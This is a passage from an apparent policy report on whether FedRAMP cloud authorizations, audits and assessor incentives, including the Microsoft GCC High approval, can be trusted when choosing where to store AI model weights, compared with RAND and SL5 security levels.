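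GAO has since closed all 25 recommendations as implemented, the last of them in fiscal year 2025. OMB now collects data on which cloud services agencies use and whether FedRAMP has their authorization letters. GAO closed the recommendation for more automated monitoring based on GSA's modernization pilot, while most services were still using the older process of monthly scans. A recommendation can therefore count as implemented once an agency has started on a solution, even if most services have not yet benefited from it.

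### Officials who relied on the authorization

The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examines what agency officials do with a package once they have it. It covers five systems that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps ran on three commercial cloud services. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023), the auditors chose the systems "nonstatistically", meaning not by random sampling.

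All three services had the correct authorizations from FedRAMP and the Defense Department. But none of the five authorizing officials had reviewed all the required documents, either when they first approved their systems or when they reassessed them. FedRAMP expected them to read the assessor's reports, the provider's POA&M and its monthly monitoring reports. All five believed the existing authorizations were enough to reduce the risk to their systems.

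The records behind those authorizations listed risks that the officials had not considered. If anything, this is mildly reassuring about the assessments, because the process had documented risks. But the officials relied on the approval instead of the record. FedRAMP described the same mistake in its January 2026 proposal for new names.

DoD OIG recommended that the services' chief information officers make the five officials re-evaluate their decisions. The Army and Navy agreed. The Air Force agreed to update its guidance but didn't say whether it would redo its authorizations. DoD OIG still lists that recommendation as open. DoD OIG also wanted cloud providers to repair every vulnerability or explain in writing why the risk to the mission was low. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which approves cloud services for the department, agreed to keep working on this with the Joint Authorization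 Board, the group of chief information officers that then governed FedRAMP.

A few weeks later, the Energy Department's inspector general published *Security over Cloud Computing Technologies at Select Department of Energy Locations* (2023). The auditors reviewed 17 cloud systems across five locations and found lapses in how the department authorized and monitored them, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DOE Inspector General Finds Lapses in Cloud Computing Services Authorization, Monitoring*. They also found 627 unmanaged accounts on a file-sharing service that were linked to headquarters email addresses, according to FCW's *Watchdog dings Energy Dept over cloud security* (2023). An AI developer has the same problem if its researchers can copy files to accounts that its security staff don't manage, even if the cloud that holds the weights is FedRAMP authorized.

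GAO's *Cloud Security* (May 2023) reviewed 15 cloud systems at the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. GAO compared each agency's documents with six practices: dividing responsibilities with the provider, controlling access, continuous monitoring, setting performance terms in contracts, following FedRAMP's requirements and planning for incidents. No agency had fully carried out all six for all its systems. For example, all four had plans for continuous monitoring but didn't always follow them.

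Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendations, and the other three departments neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials gave several reasons for the gaps, including that they had not documented their work. By April 2026, the departments had still not fully implemented nine of the 35 recommendations.

Six of those nine belong to the Treasury, and several concern the same system. When GAO asked for proof in 2025, the Treasury could not show that this system required multi-factor authentication, or that anyone had analysed the risks in the provider's FedRAMP package or read the provider's monitoring reports. The provider may have done everything required of it, because even when a cloud service offers secure login and sends accurate reports, the customer still has to turn on the secure login and read the reports.

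Homeland Security's case shows that an agency can assume a central review is enough. As a member of the Joint Authorization Board, the department helped approve cloud services for the whole government, but for three of its own systems it had not issued the authorization that FedRAMP requires from each agency. It told GAO that its work on the board ensured that providers met the programme's requirements. It has since issued two of the three authorizations.

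### Inconsistent assessors and real attacks

In 2024 a second GAO report, also titled *Cloud Security*, described growing use of FedRAMP and the obstacles to joining it. Agencies said they lacked the money and staff to sponsor a service. Providers said they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal requirements and had trouble finding sponsors.

Providers also reported problems with assessors, such as a "lack of consistency". This is the most direct finding on assessment quality in any of these reviews, but it is weak evidence and doesn't show that assessors missed flaws. The providers were describing the firms that examined them, and might have complained because one assessor was stricter than another or because an assessor changed its mind. The complaint is consistent with FedRAMP's finding, in its second 20x pilot, that assessors were unsure how much to test.

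GAO noted that OMB and the FedRAMP office had acknowledged the challenges and were already working to address them. OMB had published draft guidance in October 2023, which became Young's memorandum in July 2024. The programme path has since removed the need for a sponsor.

The HHS inspector general did more than check documents when it audited the Administration for Children and Families, a division of the department. According to JD Supra, it hired a private security firm to run penetration tests on the division's web applications and on its systems from inside and outside the network. The audit also included two phishing simulations and an analysis of how the division had set up its vulnerability scanners. It found 19 control deficiencies and an incomplete inventory of cloud systems.

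HHS OIG reported in July 2024 that data in the cloud systems it examined at the department's head office might be at risk of compromise. HHS agreed to its recommendations to use tools that check for insecure settings and to adopt a policy to ensure that qualified staff serve as security officers for cloud systems.

An audit of this kind is much better evidence of security than a check for signatures. Auditors who read only the division's plans could have confirmed that it had a scanner, but not whether the scanner was set up properly. However, the tests covered only the agency's side of its cloud systems. They could reveal an insecure setting that the agency had chosen, but not whether a FedRAMP assessor had missed a flaw on the provider's side.

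### Monitoring in 2026

In March 2026 CIGIE, the council that coordinates federal inspectors general, published *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security*. It analysed 35 reports from 2014 to 2024 by 19 inspectors general and GAO. Thirteen had findings on how agencies assessed and authorized systems, 12 on how they oversaw providers and ten on continuous monitoring. Some reports had findings in more than one of these areas.

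The working group did not check whether agencies had since fixed the problems. Its totals count reports, not systems, so they can't show what share of cloud systems had each weakness. But they do show that different auditors found the same kinds of weakness at many agencies over a decade. The Interior Department's inspector general, for instance, found an inaccurate inventory of cloud systems in 2015 and an incomplete one in 2024.

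In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found contracts that lacked required security clauses, so the department couldn't be sure that the provider would carry out work such as control assessments. CIGIE warns that without these clauses, an agency may have no remedy under the contract if someone misuses its information. If an AI developer that rents space on a certified cloud wants to see test results or hear quickly about an intrusion, it should likewise write those rights into its contract.

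GAO's most recent review, *Cybersecurity* (2026), came out in June and covers eight systems at the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA). The auditors ranked agencies by how many FedRAMP services they used and excluded those they had recently reviewed. They drew two agencies at random from the upper half and two from the lower half. At each agency they examined one finished application and one platform for building software.

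The review excluded infrastructure services, which rent out basic computing power and storage, because they are the least common type in FedRAMP's Marketplace. But a developer that needs to store model weights would probably rent an infrastructure service. The review therefore shows how agencies oversee cloud services in general, but not how they oversee the type such a developer would probably use.

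The auditors sent each agency a standard set of questions, compared its documents with federal guidance and interviewed officials. They counted a practice as fully implemented only if the agency could prove it had carried out every part.

| Practice | Fully implemented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 of 8 systems | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response and recovery | 3 of 8 systems | 5 | 0 |
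| Performance terms in the contract | 5 of 8 systems | 1 | 2 |

Only three systems, two at Transportation and one at State, fully met all three practices. The monitoring result covers several duties, and agencies did better on some than on others. They showed that they had reviewed the provider's reports for six of the eight systems, but State and the SBA could not show this for one system each. State officials told GAO that they did not hold monthly monitoring meetings with that system's provider.

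The missing audit logs are more worrying where theft is the concern. These logs record who did what on a system, and they may be the only trace of someone copying files with a stolen password. VA could not show that it had collected or reviewed the logs for either of its systems, although its own policy required it to collect them. SBA could not show this for one of its two. The auditors therefore had no evidence that agencies were reviewing these logs for three of the eight systems.

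Some gaps in incident planning were just as basic. VA officials said a vendor had tested its incident response in October 2025, but they had no record of the test to show the auditors. State couldn't produce procedures for coordinating with one of its providers during an incident, and its officials said the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization.

GAO made 12 recommendations, two to State and five each to VA and the SBA. VA agreed with all five of its recommendations and planned to act on them by November 2026, partly by installing a new monitoring system. State neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it had written formal monitoring procedures. GAO replied that State still had not shown that anyone was following them. The SBA and GSA sent no comments, so there is no formal reply from FedRAMP. GAO withdrew a draft recommendation to Transportation after the department disputed it and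 supplied new records.

Auditors had warned about the same contract problems in September 2024, when they reviewed the purchasing guidance of 24 agencies. Eleven agencies had no guidance requiring clear performance measures in cloud contracts, and 17 had none requiring a plan for what happens when a provider underperforms. According to GAO, agencies had not fully implemented 12 of the review's 17 recommendations by April 2026.

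### What nobody has retested

None of these reviews set out to repeat an assessor's tests on a provider's systems. GSA's inspector general planned to examine the accreditation of assessors but changed the review's topic. GAO compared agencies' documents with federal guidance, and the attacks HHS commissioned targeted an agency's systems. The reviews therefore do not estimate how often assessors miss flaws that an attacker could exploit.

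The samples were also small. In the 2026 review, agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of eight systems, or 38%. Even if the auditors had drawn those eight at random from all federal cloud systems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The real uncertainty is larger because the systems came from only four agencies, two from each. All five Defense Department officials had skipped required documents, but even if they had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be as low as 48%. GAO says its sample can't be generalized to other agencies. The overall finding is credible because separate teams found similar failures at different agencies in 2019, 2023 and 2026.

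Audits that rely on documents can make an agency look worse than it is, because it may have done the work without keeping a record. USAID in 2019 and Transportation in 2026 both overturned findings by producing more paperwork. Such audits can also make an agency look better than it is. GAO reports that after the 2023 review, Agriculture satisfied the auditors on one recommendation with completed checklists, and Homeland Security did so on another with screenshots. A checklist shows that someone went through a provider's reports, but not whether they would have noticed a serious problem in them.

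A long list of government customers gives someone deciding where to keep model weights only weak evidence that anyone has checked the assessor's work. If 20 agencies use a service, many of them may have relied on the same approval without reading the package behind it, as all five Defense Department officials did.

A direct check would be fairly simple. FedRAMP or an inspector general could choose some recently assessed services at random and send in a second team with the same scope, without showing it the original assessors' results. Suppose the original assessors had found 20 serious flaws across these services and the second team found 15, ten of which were on both lists. The original assessors would have caught ten of the second team's 15, or about two thirds. If they caught the same share of all the flaws, there would be about 30 in total, and they would have missed about ten, including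 five that neither team found. The true number missed would probably be higher, since both teams would tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

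## Can an assessor paid by the provider be relied on?

No outside party has measured how often FedRAMP's assessors miss serious flaws, so a customer has to judge them on other evidence, such as what the assessors gain or lose by writing a strict report, which rules bind them, and what happened in the few cases that became public.

The provider chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A firm that reports many problems can lose the client to one that reports fewer. FedRAMP has relied on private firms since a 2011 memorandum created the programme, according to its *Updating to 2026 Rules*. The 2026 rules also let FedRAMP assess a service itself, which would remove the problem, but only if it has given that service priority, which it calls "extremely rare".

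GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. But even auditors who meet those obligations are under pressure to please the client.

### The price of a strict report

The pressure to be lenient depends partly on the size of the firm. Schellman's *FedRAMP's Biggest Modernization in a Decade Opens New Doors* (2026) advertises the company as the top FedRAMP assessor and the only one to have assessed more than 200 services. A firm that large can afford to lose a client, and a scandal could drive away many others. It is harder for a firm with three clients to be strict, because it depends more on each one.

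Suppose a client is worth $1 million in future profit to its assessor, and a strict report adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the client leaves. Being strict then costs the assessor $200,000 on average. Suppose also that the assessor's whole FedRAMP business is worth $20 million, and that FedRAMP ends that business if it catches the firm being lenient. Leniency costs more than strictness if the chance of getting caught is above 1%. For a firm whose FedRAMP business is worth $3 million, the chance would have to be above about 7%.

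These figures are invented, and most assessors presumably want to do the job properly. But whether leniency makes financial sense depends heavily on how often FedRAMP notices a poor assessment and how it responds. If the usual penalty is extra training that costs the firm $100,000, leniency is still cheaper even if FedRAMP catches it every time.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on a similar arrangement, involving 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the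 researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Gujarat's factories are also very different from American cloud companies, and the 59% figure doesn't indicate how many FedRAMP assessments are wrong. But the study shows that client-paid auditing can fail badly without the regulator knowing the true figures, and that random rechecks can be part of a successful reform. FedRAMP's rules include neither random assignment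 of assessors nor routine retesting by a second firm.

### Accreditation and penalties

FedRAMP relies mainly on controlling who may assess providers. An assessor must hold accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body that checks whether firms are competent to carry out tests and inspections. The table lists the main rules for assessors in FedRAMP (2026).

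| Subject | What the assessor must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Keep its A2LA accreditation | FedRAMP withdraws recognition as soon as A2LA reports a lapse |
| Inspection | Pass an A2LA check every year and a full reassessment every two years | The firm has 75 days to correct the problem before FedRAMP marks it publicly as in remediation |
| Practice | Complete at least two assessments every two years | The firm must offer an acceptable corrective action plan or lose recognition |
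| Advice | Wait two years after advising on a service before assessing it | FedRAMP may call a meeting, require a plan or revoke recognition |
| Staff | Fill every required role with qualified people | Work by unqualified people doesn't count |

A firm that loses recognition can apply again after meeting A2LA's conditions, but a second revocation is permanent. Assessors must declare any foreign ownership or influence every year and report changes within 48 hours. This rule is useful when the threat is a foreign state, because an assessor's files describe how a service works and where its weaknesses are.

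The two-year bar stops a firm from assessing its own work, but it applies only to the same cloud service, so a firm could advise a provider on one product while assessing another. Assessors may also give advice during an assessment unless it is likely to compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP tells them to keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims and to report disagreements plainly. A ban on all advice would make little sense, since an assessor who finds an unprotected account should be able to explain how to protect it, but the exception lets the firm itself decide when its advice is likely to compromise its objectivity.

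FedRAMP's performance standards also require assessors to test accurately and completely, without letting the provider's demands influence their findings. Although these standards cover the right things, an incomplete test can look fine on paper. FedRAMP can easily spot a late document or a blank section, but only someone who knows the system well could tell that an assessor had accepted a weak explanation.

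Some poor work was evident from the assessors' documents alone. In a proposal to change the requirements for assessors, FedRAMP reported that these documents repeatedly fell short on quality and on the accuracy and completeness of testing, so providers had to resubmit their packages several times. FedRAMP raised this with the assessment firms at a meeting in fiscal 2024. The firms, in turn, complained about the cost of training junior staff.

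At the time, senior and junior assessors already had to pass a practical exercise at the Baltimore Cyber Range, a training site. The proposal would have extended this requirement to penetration testers and required senior assessors to have five years' experience and two professional certificates. But it would have dropped the certificate requirement for junior assessors and cut annual training from 32 hours to 24, while aiming the training more closely at FedRAMP's common problems.

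That may be a fair trade, because 24 relevant hours can be more useful than 32 general ones. But none of this changes what the assessor stands to lose by upsetting a client. An exam can show that someone can find an insecure setting on a practice network, but not that they will keep asking for a diagram after a large customer refuses to provide it.

### Microsoft's missing diagrams

The best-documented test of these safeguards is the approval of GCC High, Microsoft's version of Office 365 for sensitive government work. In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed that approval from internal memos, logs, emails and minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

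Microsoft first hired an assessor, and the Justice Department then made its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's Marketplace listed the service as "in process", and other agencies could adopt it during FedRAMP's review, which began that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers soon noticed that they had no adequate data-flow diagrams. A data-flow diagram shows each step information takes through a system and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without one, a reviewer can know that a provider uses good encryption without knowing where the data is readable. Likewise, a statement that model weights are encrypted would be much less useful than a map of every machine that holds them in readable form.

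Microsoft said that drawing a diagram for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption and decryption took place. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the required detail. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of material.

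Microsoft told ProPublica that it had found other ways to share the information and supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, admitted that something was always missing from the drawings, but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. A company spokesperson also said the lack of a standard had caused confusion, and denied that Microsoft had been unwilling to be open.

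The complaint about standards was probably partly justified. But two people who had helped build Microsoft's cloud services for federal customers said the company's engineers had struggled for years to map its products, which contain decades-old code. If the engineers couldn't map them, a better template would not have been enough. Microsoft rejected a reviewer's comparison of the system to spaghetti, but acknowledged that it is continually working to separate and strengthen the system's parts.

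### What the assessors said in private

Two assessment firms worked on GCC High, first Coalfire and then its replacement, Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment.

FedRAMP had encouraged this kind of confidential contact because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a client openly. People who had worked with the programme said the contact brought up problems the government might otherwise have missed, but also undermined the idea of an independent assessment. If an assessor has to share its doubts with FedRAMP privately, an agency reading the official report will not learn of them.

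Kratos recommended the service in its official assessment. It told ProPublica that it stood by that recommendation and "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine. It also said that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that Kratos did not regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a secret channel. Coalfire asked for written questions, then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no private channel and had always responded to requests from Kratos and FedRAMP. GSA did not answer questions about the practice, but said an assessor should record such problems formally so the provider can fix them.

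The claim about private doubts depends on one unnamed reviewer's memory, and Kratos denies its substance. However, Kratos confirmed that FedRAMP had placed it on a corrective action plan. The former reviewer said FedRAMP wanted the firm to push back harder against Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training. So FedRAMP noticed and acted on what it considered weak work, but the penalty was mild and did not produce the missing information.

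If assessors follow the 2026 rule to include failures and disputes in their summaries, agencies will see disagreements that used to stay private. But an assessor that feared losing its client in 2020 would still fear that today, and the provider would now be the first to read the summary.

### From refusal to approval

In the summer of 2023, after Chinese hackers had broken into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, got a call from the White House's chief information security officer. Conrad came away believing the White House would support him if he held firm with Microsoft. In October he ended the review, which meant Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted approval. By then his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, and they still lacked the diagrams.

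The 480 hours equal 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Averaged over the three and a half years since April 2020, that is less than three hours a week for a product used by several federal agencies.

One reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team had found a problem every time it managed to look inside part of the system. The reviewer also said the team was asking no more of Microsoft than of other providers.

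Bergin asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, said Rogers still considers FedRAMP's approach misguided and believes FedRAMP wrongly dismissed the department's extensive evaluation. The company said the hiring was unconnected to the approval. The Justice Department declined to comment, and GSA did not respond to questions about the meeting.

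Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so Bergin said it should have raised any concerns about Kratos's work with Kratos. This is the best argument on Microsoft's side, because a provider that hires a recognised firm and passes its assessment can reasonably ask why that isn't enough. But if FedRAMP had to accept every recognised assessor's conclusion, its own review could never correct a bad one.

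Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence from Microsoft. It got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High, but found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

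This second review makes it less likely that the dispute was only about how to draw diagrams, because a different team using a different approach also lost confidence. Microsoft said that FedRAMP had never given it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language would normally go with a rejection.

FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the service, and judged that approval with continued oversight offered better value. In an attached report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the package carefully. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions. GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made significant reforms since the product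 arrived in 2020.

Refusing to approve GCC High may not have been safer in the short run. Agencies would have had to move their email and documents in a hurry, possibly to something worse, and the Justice Department regarded GCC High as an improvement on the old government data centres. But the approval reflected how hard it would have been for agencies to stop using the service. Someone choosing a host for model weights doesn't have that problem and can pick another provider.

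### Engineers missing from the security plan

The Justice Department's rules allowed only US citizens to help run or maintain its computer systems unless it granted a waiver. In 2025 its officials discovered that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service government systems, including GCC High. They learned this from a ProPublica investigation, not from Microsoft or FedRAMP, according to a department employee.

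A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that the security plan the company gave the Justice Department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft had also failed to tell the Defense Department about the practice, which ProPublica reported in July 2025. The company said the work was closely monitored and had several layers of protection. It stopped using China-based engineers first for Defense Department work and later for all government systems. The Defense Department opened an investigation.

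ProPublica does not report that any of these engineers stole or damaged anything. The arrangement still matters a great deal if an AI developer fears theft by a foreign government, which can pressure people who live under its laws. An assessor can confirm every claim in a provider's security plan and still not learn who does the maintenance and from where. The developer should therefore ask its host to list the countries from which anyone, including contractors and people working through supervised sessions, can reach the systems holding its weights.

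### When the provider deceives the assessor

Even a strict, independent assessor can be misled. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a government contractor for allegedly misrepresenting the security of a cloud platform, according to a law firm's alert, WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). The platform's customers included the Army, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies the contractor as Accenture Federal Services.

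According to the GSA OIG notice, prosecutors allege that from March 2020 to at least November 2021 the manager hid the platform's failure to meet FedRAMP and Defense Department requirements. ProPublica reports that she allegedly concealed problems from the company's assessors and told colleagues to hide the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had reported the matter to the government itself.

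If the allegations are true, the deception lasted about 20 months. An assessor that sees only what the provider demonstrates will have trouble catching such deception, no matter who pays the assessor. The 2026 requirement to inspect the safeguards themselves should help a little. The threat of prosecution also helps, and may do more than FedRAMP's own penalties because individuals can be prosecuted as well as companies. But prosecutors usually need an insider to report the deception, and by then a thief may have had years to exploit the weakness it hid.

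### A smaller office and more approvals

FedRAMP's own staff are the main check on a lenient or misled assessor, and their number has fallen sharply. The office had about 80 staff at the start of 2025 and 20 by July. It had 28 in September, after losing more than 50 over the fiscal year, according to MeriTalk. Its funding fell from about $24 million in fiscal 2024 to about $10 million in fiscal 2026. Part of the earlier money was temporary pandemic funding, but the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency also cut the programme's staff and budget.

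Approvals rose over the same period. In its first 13 years, the programme approved a little more than 350 services, or about 27 a year. In fiscal 2025 it approved 131 on the Rev5 route and 13 in the 20x pilot, according to FedRAMP (2025), more than five times the earlier average. Nearly 90 services were already in the queue at the start of that year, so part of the increase came from working through a backlog.

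The FedRAMP Board also changed the purpose of the final review, letting reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk instead of trying to remove all of it. By December 2024, the month it approved GCC High, FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff to clearing the backlog. Final reviews that had taken more than a year now took less than 30 days.

Some of the old delay was surely waste, and agencies gain nothing from a package that sits unread for months. But a reviewer with 30 days can't keep asking the same question, as the GCC High reviewers did, and eventually treat the lack of an answer as the finding. People who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disagreed, saying it now has stronger oversight and accountability. FedRAMP's published results for fiscal 2025 count submissions, approvals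 and meetings, but not the errors its reviewers found in assessors' work, so they don't show who is right.

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the office set itself several goals. It reached most of them late, if at all.

| Goal for fiscal 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Finish the second 20x pilot by December 2025 | Finished in March 2026 |
| Open 20x to all Low (Class B) and Moderate (Class C) services by March 2026 | Opened in July 2026 |
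| Start a 20x pilot for High (Class D) by September 2026 | Still asking for comments on the requirements in October |
| Grow to about 43 staff | About two dozen in March 2026; advertised the first four of its new engineering posts in May |

A government shutdown took up the first six weeks of the year, which explains part of the delay. By early November 2026, the 20x route had produced seven Class A certifications and one full Class C, in addition to about 26 from the pilots at Classes B and C, according to Will. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. The same small office also had to teach the new rules, and FedRAMP (2026) described three public events in July and daily replies to questions.

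In September 2025, FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk. It had almost ten open posts that it couldn't fill because of a federal hiring freeze. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) announced a recruitment drive in May 2026, starting with four lead engineers, with more junior posts to follow. In July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote that federal hiring was "terribly broken" and criticised the preference it gives to veterans. *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA put him on leave on 31 July and brought him back in late August.

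The new engineers serve for two years, after which FedRAMP expects them to move to the private sector or stay in government. This could attract good people who don't want a career in government, but it also means that some reviewers will soon be looking for jobs at the companies whose packages they review, or at the firms that assess those companies. FedRAMP could limit this second conflict of interest by not letting engineers review packages from any company they are talking to about a job.

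### From GCC High to the other services

The GCC High case can't show how common the problem is. It is one service out of more than 600, and reporters investigated it because it was unusual. FedRAMP had often approved services with conditions, but not after its reviewers had found problems everywhere they looked. But the other services aren't necessarily fine just because nobody has published their internal memos.

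Some of what went wrong was specific to Microsoft. It had old and tangled code, a product the government already depended on, and a large department willing to argue for it. A small company that refused to supply diagrams for three years would probably have had no agency to defend it, and FedRAMP could have rejected it with little disruption. The reviewers' remark that Amazon and Google routinely provided the diagrams is modest evidence in favour of those two companies, but it is a general recollection, not an assessment of their security.

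Other parts of the story apply more widely, because any assessor can receive incomplete answers from the client that pays it and have to decide whether to insist on full ones. The case shows that a service can hold a recognised assessor's recommendation, a major department's approval and a FedRAMP authorization while FedRAMP's own experts can't say how secure it is. The reviewers' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, so the case doesn't establish that it was insecure.

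In this case FedRAMP's staff, not the assessor's official report, recorded the problems. The date of a certificate also matters. Services approved since December 2024 have had a faster final review with a narrower purpose, so their certificates depend more on the assessor's work. A developer that wants to store weights with such a service should ask for any cover report or conditions that FedRAMP attached, and ask whether the provider has changed assessors and why. It should also ask to speak to the assessor without the provider present, and find out what information the assessor requested and never received. If the weights are valuable enough, the developer can hire its own firm, one whose next contract doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill, to test the systems that will hold them.

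## Do the requirements address a state attacker seeking model weights?

Even an honest and thorough assessor tests a service only against FedRAMP's requirements. FedRAMP wrote them to protect agencies' data, and at High (Class D) they make many kinds of theft harder. But they include almost none of the protections that security specialists recommend specifically for model weights, and they often let the provider decide how strong a safeguard has to be.

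### Five classes of attacker

Specialists approach this question with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Matching security level |
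|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks on whoever is vulnerable | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

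A state attacker can belong to either of the top two classes, OC4 or OC5, and the gap between them is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

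RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A provider with an excellent record against criminals could therefore have no defence against those eight.

The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed much more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed opinion, and nobody has shown by experiment that an SL4 system stops an OC4 attack.

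RAND mentions FedRAMP High once in its benchmarks, as one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to those in the three lower levels. So RAND's experts thought High was useful against a state attacker, but far from sufficient.

### Work on the top level since 2024

Several groups have since used or extended RAND's scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of the scale's original authors, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write voluntary security standards for frontier AI developers.

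The most detailed work is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

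The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that FedRAMP also takes its controls from. It fills in the blanks in existing controls and adds guidance on how to apply them to weights. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. The full version will start from the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information, which include FedRAMP High.

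The SL5 draft applies just over 40 controls, and about half of them are already in FedRAMP's High list. The difference is often in the details that a control leaves to the organization. For example, SC-07(21) requires an organization to isolate system components that it chooses itself. A High provider might isolate its payment system. In the SL5 draft, the isolated components are "weight enclaves", small networks containing only the machines that need to read the weights. Each enclave stays within one building, has no connection to the internet and runs only code that the organization has tested and signed.

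Encryption is similar. FedRAMP requires encryption software that has passed government validation. For links between buildings, the SL5 draft requires dedicated encryption devices validated to a higher level, and each link must have two devices from different suppliers. A service could therefore meet FedRAMP's version of the control without meeting the SL5 draft's.

### Seven routes to the weights

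The table compares FedRAMP's High list with the catalogue it came from. The last column shows protections that RAND or the SL5 draft recommends but neither the High list nor the catalogue specifies.

| Route | High requires | The catalogue offers, but High omits | Neither specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Phishing-resistant login; monitoring for unusual account use | Approval by two people for critical actions | Tools that let staff use weights without being able to copy them |
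| Unpublished software flaws | Approved software only; penetration tests | A mix of technologies, so that one flaw doesn't open everything | A minimum number of independent layers of defence |
| Insiders | Background screening; insider-threat training | A programme to detect insider threats across the company | Tests of employees' integrity |
| Suppliers | Supplier reviews; checks for counterfeit parts | Security terms that also bind subcontractors | A minimum standard for how suppliers build software |
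| Physical access | Guards, locks and visitor records | Double-door entrances; shielding against radio leaks | Construction rules for intelligence facilities |
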